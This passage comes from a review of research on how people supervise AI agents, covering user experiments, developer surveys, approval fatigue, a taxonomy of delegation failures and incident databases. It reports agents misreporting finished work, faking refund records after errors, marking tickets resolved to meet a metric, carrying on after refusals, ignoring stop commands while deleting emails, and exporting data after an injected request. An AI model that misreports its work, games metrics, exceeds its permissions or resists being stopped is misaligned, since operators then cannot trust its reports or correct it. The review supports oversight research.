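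Participants caught the billing defect 9 times out of 12, the best result for any task. The worst result was for a program that merged overlapping classes in the same room. It wrongly joined two classes when one started just as the other ended, and only one person in 12 caught the error. Average confidence on that task was still 4.08 out of 5. The billing defect may have been easier to catch because most people have dealt with a refund. If so, a bookkeeper might do well on billing errors without knowing any Python, but she would still need to know that she could test the program with a made-up refund.

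Some participants left part of the checking to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, the unusual inputs on which programs tend to fail. Another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Using the agent's tests can work if the person understands what they cover. Otherwise, the tests may omit the same requirement that the agent overlooked when it wrote the code.

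Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The resolution rate then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. About 91% of people did extra checks both before and after this feedback, but afterwards more of them recognised the defect when they saw it. Their confidence hardly changed. One participant said the feedback made them suspect a trap in the questions, so the improvement is weak evidence that training would help people at work, where tasks are not designed to contain traps.

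### How many defects would get through

Suppose an agent produces 100 pieces of work, and ten of them contain a silent defect. At the overall detection rate in this study, a person checking the work would catch about four defects and miss six. At the beginners' rate, she would catch about two and miss eight. If she also accepts all 90 good pieces, checking reduces the share of faulty work from 10% to about 6% at the overall rate and 8.5% at the beginners' rate. If she is as overconfident as the participants were, she will feel sure about five of the six defective pieces she accepts at the overall rate.

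This is only an illustration, because the beginners' rate comes from six people who caught two defects between them. One more catch would have raised it from 17% to 25%. Whether a defect was caught also depended more on its type than on the person's skill. If all ten defects were as easy to catch as the billing one, two or three would go unnoticed, compared with nine if they were all as hard as the one involving back-to-back classes.

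### Whether a better display of the agent's steps helps

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used everyday questions, which are more relevant to office managers than coding tasks. Their agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, browses the web, works with files and runs code. As it works, it displays a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

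In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and followed them using the ordinary trace. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine completed pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

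The one failed pizza order is a small example of why an agent's own report does not verify its work. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. For the second study, the team made three shorter displays by hand and asked 12 people to judge whether finished answers were right. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study.

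| Display | What it contained | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | A diagram of the main steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

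The comparison is rough because each display came with different questions, but participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several people who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. If an agent opens the right page but copies the wrong price, a diagram of its steps will still look fine. Participants liked the list of assumptions because it included choices they had not known the agent was making. One preferred the specification because the other displays did not show what the agent had failed to find.

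For the last study, the team built the specification into the full trace and linked each item to the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, with about five minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new display. The average time they took to correctly identify a wrong answer fell from 271 seconds with the ordinary trace to 230 with the new display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence in it was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

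The two extra correct judgements came from two right answers that people using the ordinary trace had rejected, not from finding more errors. The percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The study had too few participants to rule out some benefit from the new display.

The extra confidence may have come from the green ticks. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a tick beside it. The display made the agent's report easier to search but did not check whether it was true. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may explain why the results for the two displays were so similar. Several said they would want something quicker in everyday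 life.

People also tended to check whatever was easiest to check. For example, nine of the 12 participants checked calculations, but people often missed an error in another part of the work. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

### Attention that follows the agent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who watch an agent as it works instead of reviewing the results afterwards. The web pages in the study contained dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers recruited 22 adults through social media and word of mouth and did not require any technical skill. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, doing eight others. Viewers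 could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent.

Compared with people working alone, those watching the agent avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often and two less often. The other four were ties at 100%, which Tang and colleagues count as improvements. However, much of the credit probably belongs to Operator. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are also where the supervisors did worst:

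| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance against the user's interest | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choices | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information made to look unimportant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so any single row is weak evidence. But the pattern matters for anyone who relies on an agent to ask before it does something risky, because the agent can recognise that the user should make a decision and the user can still make a bad one.

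Supervision helped partly because people were cautious. They stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and often avoided a trick without identifying it. But they also noticed less of the page. When asked whether they had seen anything manipulative, people said no 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. The difference is small but consistent with the interviews, which showed that several participants had looked only at the product the agent picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the page and decided they might be too small.

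The screen layout made this worse. One panel showed the agent's plan and another the web page, and eight people described switching between them, often missing actions as the page changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices. If the office manager watched the agent pay the printer firm, she would see the firm's invoice. The record of her earlier payment is somewhere the agent never opened, so she would have to think to look for it herself.

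### Failures that newcomers did not recognise

The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) are probably the most like the office manager. The 31 people ranged in age from 18 to over 65. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. They used either Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent, to plan a holiday, make slides or budget a 2,000-dollar training allowance. The researchers planted no errors and measured no detection rate, so the study has no figure to compare with the 39%, but it describes in detail how newcomers interpret the problems an agent runs into.

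Shome and colleagues identify five barriers. People did not know what the agents could do or how much to tell them. The agents asked for passwords and made personal choices before people had come to trust them. They did not adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved, and people had few ways to steer them or recover from their errors. They produced more text than people could absorb, which made the important steps hard to find. They also often failed to detect that they were stuck.

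Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Many did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Operator generally froze without an error message, and participants blamed the website, their computer's security settings, or themselves. "I didn't realize it was failing," one said. Unlike the programmers in the gym study, who had a comment that identified exactly what was broken, these newcomers had only a frozen screen and could not tell whether the agent was stuck or just slow.

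When Operator asked one participant to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, she thought it was handing the whole job back to her. Others were surprised that an agent wrote code to make slides, and one felt shut out of the process as a result. When a first attempt went badly, several people thought it would be quicker to start again than to have the agent correct it. Starting again is a workable way to recover from a bad slide deck, but it would not reverse a mistaken payment.

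Despite these problems, participants gave the agents average usability ratings of 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task, and judged them leniently even when tasks failed. Shome and colleagues think novelty may be part of the reason. An operator's satisfaction in the first week is probably no better a guide to the quality of the agent's work than her confidence is.

### How far the results carry over

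None of these researchers measured how many of an agent's silent errors people without technical training catch. Even the beginners in the gym study could read and write simple scripts, and they had completed a short programming exercise first. An office manager checking code would probably do worse than their 16.7%, since she could not read it and could only try out the finished program. She has the advantage with invoices, so 39% may be too low an estimate for her there.

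People who know the subject can still miss an agent's mistakes. In one study, technology workers judged answers to questions that took no technical skill, such as comparing aquarium prices. They had a browser and several minutes for each answer, but they accepted 11 of 24 wrong ones. Similarly, most of the programmers' misses came from not thinking of the right thing to test, and a person with no programming background can have the same problem with a spreadsheet.

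People might do better or worse outside the laboratory. Participants had no money or data of their own at risk, and one programmer said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort. People whose own bank accounts are connected may check more carefully. But participants also knew that researchers were watching, and faulty code appeared in four of the programmers' six tasks, which may have made them more alert. An office manager's agent might make one serious mistake in a month, on a busy day when nobody has asked her to grade its work. Surveys and usage records are needed to show how closely people check under those conditions.

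A one-hour session is also too short to test Bainbridge's point about lost practice. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their own coding skills were getting rusty because AI now wrote everything. To measure this loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same operators for months and test them again after a long run of good results.

Most of the errors in these studies were wrong answers to the task. Only the study of dark patterns comes close to testing whether people notice changes they did not ask for. In one of its tasks, the web page added an extra item to the shopping cart. 70% of the people working alone avoided the trick, and so did everyone who was watching the agent. But the cart was on the screen in front of them, and none of these studies required people to notice a change in a folder they had no reason to open.

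## Surveys and usage records on how people supervise agents

Surveys and usage records show how people supervise agents under real deadlines and with real files at stake, but they seldom show whether the agent's work was right. They also can't show how many errors an operator misses, because nobody plants a known number of errors in ordinary work.

### Careful with the code, less careful with the actions

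Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They wanted to know whether people who are careful about an agent's code are as careful about its actions. A command that deletes data or reads a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code the agent delivers, so a person can review every line and still miss it.

The team recruited participants in August and September 2026, partly through LinkedIn and referrals and partly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They received 583 submissions and rejected almost two-thirds. They first removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplicates and failed attention checks (five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models). They then removed 251 that were completed in under 13 minutes, and seven more after a close reading,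 including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The 13-minute minimum excluded only people from the LinkedIn and referral group, and it removed two-thirds of those still in it. Removing so many could distort the results, but the main findings were in the same direction in both groups. The respondents were volunteers, most of them in the United States, and half used agents every day.

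About half of respondents (105 of 202) said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Of those 105, 64 (61%) also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 61% is less worrying than it sounds because it includes developers who often approved just one of the seven listed types of action without close review. For any single type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Approving a familiar web search without much thought is reasonable, and Wu and colleagues treat these answers as habits rather than mistakes.

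Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to databases or live settings. They may simply be more careful people, but a diff also gives them something specific to check before they approve, unlike a prompt that reads only "Allow the agent to update records?"

Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and did not use more safeguards to compensate. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2%. The researchers suspect that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of each task. Many agents also apply one permission setting to a whole session or project,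 which encourages developers to grant the same autonomy across tasks.

Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents tended to review agents' actions less closely. Of the 147 who knew of at least one problem, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, an adjustment that matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. The survey cannot show whether the awareness or the weaker review came first, and some developers may have learned of a problem because their own carelessness caused it.

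These developers nonetheless used approval more than any other safeguard. Some 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, while only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Yet 41% said their agents often claim to have finished when parts of the work are missing or broken.

The researchers also asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, and grouped 175 written answers by theme. Two-thirds wanted more reliable work, and 59% asked for at least one kind of protection against unreliable work: seeing what the agent does and why (35%), limiting what it can reach (34%), or containing and undoing its mistakes (19%). One respondent wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible", so that an agent would struggle to cause a "large, silent failure". Undoing mistakes may have come last because programmers can already reverse changes with Git, and an office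 manager without a similar tool would have more reason to put it first.

### Supervision before, during and after a run

A survey can record that people review an agent's work, but not what they mean by "review". Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and asked them to describe their oversight in their own words. The developers gave examples of all four forms of oversight work and of how each falls short.

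| Form of oversight | What one developer did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Kept a list of things the agent must never delete | Another developer had barely looked at the settings and used the defaults |
| Joint planning | Wrote the core of the code by hand when the agent's plan kept missing the point | Developers could not always tell beforehand how much detail the agent needed |
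| Live monitoring | Glanced at the agent's stated reasoning to see whether its actions matched | Most developers rarely watched at all |
| Later review | Read and approved every line | Each time the agent fixed something, developers had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts |

Live monitoring was rare partly because these developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. They noticed trouble indirectly, such as when a run took unusually long. One developer found that new instructions did not get a confused agent back on track, and so would stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. A year later, 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Longer tasks might explain the difference, but some respondents may also have chosen this answer when they only glance at the output occasionally.

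The developers took several shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Many skimmed the work. One gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although both can easily make the same mistake.

They also tended to trust the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Experienced developers occasionally have to judge work in an area they don't know well, but an office manager who asked an agent to build her a database would have to do so constantly.

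### What people think they have permitted

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people respond when an agent asks for permission. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, half of whom worked in Sweden. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

People tended to assume a permission covered only the task they had in mind, but the agent could use it for anything the setting allowed. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another gave full permission and found that the agent had created extra files and edited the project's introductory notes. Both agents may have stayed within their permissions. If the office manager connects the accounts mailbox so that her agent can read invoices, it can also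 read her correspondence with the bank.

Refusals are just as ambiguous. One practitioner turned down several requests from an agent that was supposed to ask first. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new route respected the limits they had tried to set. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, which is often useful. But an office manager who rejects a payment to the printer firm might mean "use the other account" or "don't pay them at all", and a "Deny" button does not record which. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach.

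Nearly all the survey respondents (98%) were more willing to grant permission when the agent could only read, and 82% were more willing when it worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Majorities said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (62%) or to email or other personal information (59%). Programmers can easily refuse access to email because a coding agent rarely needs it, but the invoice agent can't work without it. Read-only access is also less safe than it seems, since it doesn't prevent prompt injection.

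The practitioners also considered whether they could undo an action. One was wary of deletion requests and relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. The researchers suggest that permission prompts should show whether and how the user can reverse the action. This would help non-experts even more, because they are less likely to know this already.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users.

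The approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. If 95 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve 95%. The rate does not show how many prompts people read or whether they refused the right ones.

Only 48% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" once the requests started to look alike. Another said that if they had three hours to deliver something, they would test the code without reading it and ship it if it worked. Someone else complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

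An operator may approve an action because she trusts the agent, is tired or has a deadline, and the record of the click is the same in each case. This is a problem for products that learn from a user's past decisions. If she approves a hundred payments without reading the prompts, the software may infer that she wants the next one approved automatically.

People tire of some prompts more than others. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra powers, and 64% at requests they did not expect. These habits might help people catch an agent that suddenly asks to delete a folder. They would not help much with the printer firm's duplicate invoice, because a prompt to pay 3,900 to a known supplier looks like any other payment prompt.

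In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of the listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to report doing this.

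These answers probably understate the problem, since few people like to call themselves careless. Salerno and colleagues' respondents also answered inconsistently, with 70% saying they pay close attention to permissions but fewer than half saying they read the requests carefully. Similarly, 73% of survey respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but when interviewees had to explain their understanding, almost half described it as partial or absent.

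### Growing skill or growing complacency

Usage records avoid the problem of flattering answers in surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. It also reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

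Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to stop the agent partway through one. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Under this interpretation, people become more skilled and learn where their attention is most useful. A long run of good results may instead make them complacent.

The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest form of complacency, in which people stop looking altogether. But some of the rise may come from people objecting in a different way, not more often. A person who approves each step can reject a bad one at the prompt, whereas a person who has switched on automatic approval can only interrupt. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more often without being more watchful.

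The new and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Casual users and people who gave up after a bad experience would not have reached that number. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the increase may come from people adjusting the product to suit them.

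The surveys provide more evidence of complacency. Wu and colleagues found that people who give agents more autonomy also look less closely at the actions they approve. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 32% said they watch an agent less once it has proved reliable. In the gym experiment, people who often delegated work to AI were not measurably better at catching defects.

Still, people do intervene, and their reasons suggest what they watch for. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is going in the wrong direction, and 51% because it has changed more than they asked. Only 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

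The most plausible explanation is that experienced users pay more attention to the overall direction of the work and less to individual actions. This suits a programmer who can throw away a bad draft, but it offers little protection against a fast, irreversible action, such as the single command that deleted PocketOS's database. Such an action may finish before the operator notices that something is wrong.

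To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many harmful steps went uninterrupted and how many interruptions prevented harm. They would have to follow up with users, perhaps weeks later, to find out what broke.

### How organisations limit their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that organisations run for their staff or customers. They surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in live or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams.

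Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it runs fewer than five. Stopping this often limits how far a mistake can spread, but these answers are not evidence of how carefully people check at each stop. The fatigue findings suggest that people who intervene this often may only be clicking "continue".

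The researchers also asked how systems were evaluated, and 74% of the 31 people who answered said that subject experts, operators or users check whether the output is correct. The researchers interpret this as depending "mainly" on human evaluation, but people could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one they relied on most. Another language model judged the output in 52% of systems. All the interviewed teams that did this also kept people involved. The model scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest.

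Many of the teams also built limits into the system so that they relied less on people paying attention. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, engineers had set the overall sequence of steps in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another agent investigates faults in live software but cannot change anything, so it writes a report for an engineer.

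This arrangement splits the operator's job between engineers, who decide what the agent can access, and people who know the subject, who often check what it produces. A clinician or a salesperson can do that checking without understanding software. The office manager also knows her subject, but she has to set the agent's limits herself or rely on whatever the low-code tool provides.

Even experts may not find out quickly that an agent was wrong. The insurance team learned of errors through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Programmers can run tests within minutes, but most of the other teams had no fast automatic check.

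Pan and colleagues collected the survey responses between July and October 2025, largely through events and networks they were connected to. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed, and organisations may well allow longer runs now. The sample includes only agents that reached at least a pilot, so it shows how teams supervise agents they consider worth running and provides little evidence about those they abandoned.

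### What may carry over to non-expert operators

The surveys and interviews did not set out to study people without technical training, but a later Anthropic analysis comes closer. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Its researchers ask whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work, and say they do not yet have a full answer. Their subjects are also unusually committed, since Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, while the office manager may spend ten minutes a day on her invoice agent.

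Approval fatigue probably carries over to non-expert operators, because it doesn't depend on programming. The increase in interruptions probably doesn't carry over, because it comes from people who sit at a screen while the agent works, and nobody is watching an agent that runs before the office opens.

Prompts may also fail because non-experts don't understand them. A developer who approves a command without reading it could usually have worked out what it does, but an office manager might read every word of a request to "modify the production configuration" and still not know what she is agreeing to. She could judge a payment prompt more easily, provided it shows the supplier, the amount and the date of the last payment. But if it arrives among forty requests to open emails and fill in rows, she will probably approve it with the rest.

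## What users know about agent failures, and what training and law require

A permission prompt helps only an operator who can recognize a bad action. Researchers have catalogued how agents fail and asked users which failures they have encountered. There is far less evidence on whether training can teach people to catch those failures.

### Seven kinds of failure

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) presents MANDATE, a taxonomy of delegation failures built from 163,487 Reddit posts. The posts came from eight communities about AI tools and dated from January 2025 to June 2026. A delegation failure occurs when an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect. An agent that fixes a bug but also rewrites three unrelated files counts, even if the program now works, while an agent that can't fix the bug does not.

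The researchers collected 15 posts about failures from each community and sorted the 120 posts into categories. A language model then searched larger samples for failures that did not fit these categories, which added six and brought the total to 23, in seven groups. When the model labelled the whole collection, it found that 4,367 posts, or just under 3%, reported at least one failure. In a check against human readers, its labels were nearly always right, but it missed about a third of the failures the readers had found.

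The table applies the seven groups to the invoice agent. The shares come from Mittal and colleagues, while the examples, signs and responses are hypothetical.

| Group | Share of reported failures | What the invoice agent might do | Visible sign | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Report a payment that never went through | The payment is missing from the bank statement | Check everything else in that report against the bank |
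| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Change a supplier's bank details without asking | A change in a record that was not part of the task | Remove its access to supplier records, then correct the details |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Agree that an invoice is a duplicate because she suggested it | Its answer changes with no new evidence | Look up the invoice herself |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Mark every invoice "processed" to clear the list | The list is empty, but suppliers send reminders | Count payments, not labels |
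| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Skip the check for earlier payments that she told it to make | The log shows a payment with no search before it | Pause payments and require her approval for each one |
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Reopen the same unreadable attachment all night | A growing usage bill and no new rows | Stop the run and set a limit on time or spending |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Attach the whole spreadsheet to an email | The attachment in the sent folder | Cut off its access, then find out who received the file |

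The shares are a poor guide to the failures she will meet, because they reflect what people chose to post, largely in communities of programmers. Mittal and colleagues also looked for communities about writing and administrative work, but the ones they found were tiny and mostly inactive. The largest category, an agent that keeps running without making progress, came up most often among people who run smaller models on their own computers. Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from about 31% of reports to 21%, while termination and resource failures rose. Because the shares add up to 100%, the adherence share could have fallen even if agents broke just as many instructions.

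Misrepresentation harms verification the most because it affects the report an operator would naturally read first. In one scenario based on real posts, an agent said it had created a document and updated three others, but the new file was empty and the other three had not changed. Agents also understate what they can do. One user's agent said it could not email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. The Replit agent made a similar error when it wrongly said that rollback would not work. In all these cases the evidence was in the files or the product's settings, and asking the agent again would not have produced it.

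Autonomy boundary failures include asking too often as well as too rarely. Agents took important actions without asking in 4.2% of reports and requested needless confirmation in 1.2%. An operator who has experienced the first problem may respond by requiring approval for everything, which leads to approval fatigue.

In one of the adherence scenarios, which could have happened in any small shop, an agent had been issuing customer refunds correctly through a payment service. The company then changed its access keys as part of routine security, and the service began to return errors. The agent responded by editing the refund records directly in the database, so they showed refunds that customers never received. The operator discovered this only in a routine audit. The visible sign was an error followed by apparent success. An operator who changes a password, a form or a supplier's details should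 check the next run by hand, even if the agent has been reliable for months.

Deceptive optimisation is rare in the reports but easy to cause by accident. One user judged a support agent by how quickly it resolved customers' requests, and the agent began marking them as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix. Operators can reduce this risk by judging the work by something the agent cannot write itself, such as a bank balance or a customer's reply.

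### What experienced users notice

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who often delegate work to agents. About 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and more than half also used agents for administrative tasks. Each person read scenarios for five of the 23 categories, said whether they had experienced each kind of failure, and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

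Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 categories. Once participants saw examples, every category was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. An operator asked to list what might go wrong will probably leave out failures she has already seen, so working from a page of concrete examples could help her more than relying on memory.

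People tended to rate failures as more serious when they thought them harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People rated bypassing a security control 4.24 for severity and exposing information 4.14, but wrongly describing the agent's own tools only 1.83. The failures that were both serious and hard to notice included acting without permission, giving other agents too much power, and misreporting completed work.

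Both ratings are opinions about scenarios, and they are not independent. A person may call a failure serious because she thinks she would miss it. The result does not show that harmful errors are harder to notice, although the incidents and experiments give other reasons to worry about silent errors.

Participants who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than did those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. The study can't show that experience teaches people to detect failures, mainly because people can report only the failures they noticed. Suppose ten operators' agents each send the wrong attachment, and four operators notice. In a survey, those four say they have experienced the failure and that it was easy to spot, while the other six say it has never happened to them. The experienced group then appears better at noticing the failure,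 even though experience hasn't taught them to detect it.

The ratings also measure expectations. Participants read a description of each failure instead of having to find it, so the failures were bound to look more obvious than they would in a full inbox. In the gym experiment, which did measure detection, frequent delegation had no measurable benefit.

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than those who only found it plausible, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that the problem is manageable. But the study recruited frequent users, so people who gave up on agents after a serious failure were unlikely to take part.

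Changing the agent's instructions was participants' most common longer-term remedy, at 36% of the measures. People tended to suggest tighter permissions for agents that overstepped and manual checks for agents that misreported. One participant had started reviewing every change "rather than trusting the agent's summary". People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest permission changes, while those who had experienced one leaned towards better instructions and more checking. The less experienced participants had the sounder instinct here, because a model may not follow its instructions.

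### Failures that people could not stop

Knowing the signs is of little use if the operator sees them too late or can't stop the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied this problem in 695 incidents from two public databases. They use "agent" very broadly, to include chatbots, voice assistants and a car's driver-assistance system. In about two-thirds of the incidents, a person was involved in each of the system's actions. The researchers call these cases low-autonomy and the rest high-autonomy.

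Of their 12 kinds of failure, four concern what happens after an error. One incident could count under several.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or take over, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
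| Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Undetected errors were usually in work that looked finished. The consultancy Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted them after publication. The formatting looked normal, so finding the errors meant looking up the references. For the office manager, the equivalent is checking the spreadsheet against the original invoice.

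The cases of late intervention include the nine-second deletion at PocketOS and the export of 45,000 customer records from a financial firm. The firm used an agent to reconcile its records, and the agent exported the data after someone sent it a request that read like routine administration. The export required no approval, and the log recorded it only after the data had left, so the log could help explain what happened but could not have prevented it.

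Failed handovers are more surprising, because the person has already noticed the problem, which is the difficult part. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her Gmail inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. By the time she got to her computer and shut down the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In another incident, an Australian telecoms company's system kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

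Wang and colleagues observe that the controls that worked were generally outside the conversation with the agent. Before the first real run, the office manager should therefore find out how to disconnect the agent from the mailbox and the bank, and whether she can do it from her phone. Withdrawing its access at the bank works even if the model does not act on a typed "stop", which it receives as just another message.

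All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure but not whether one occurs. However, they studied only failures, so their data can't show how often agents succeed at each level. A manager who approves every payment may still approve a bad one, but she may well prevent others. Their search also missed some incidents. In a sample of 280 records it had not picked up, 23 belonged in the study.

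### What the public expects to go wrong

Research on the wider public has focused on chatbots. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025. Each person read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot. The scenarios drew on real incidents and covered 12 kinds of failure, such as made-up facts, biased data and people passing off AI writing as their own. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked whether the scenarios matched the intended failures.

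Half of the participants saw only the beginning of a story, such as one in which someone asks Waso for nut-free recipes, and had to describe something that could go wrong. The other half also saw the failure and judged how likely it was. In the first group, 27.8% of responses mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination. People rarely brought up malicious use, improper data collection, or companies' failure to explain what a system can't do. When participants were asked for their opinions of the technology's abilities, 54.8% of answers were purely positive. One person described AI as "non biased and fact based".

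Li and colleagues conclude that people are most aware of failures they can see in the output. That fits the results, but each participant had to name one possible problem, so those who chose hallucination may have known of others. The sample was also unusually familiar with AI. About 93% used at least one AI tool, and 57% of those users considered themselves proficient, so the wider public may know less.

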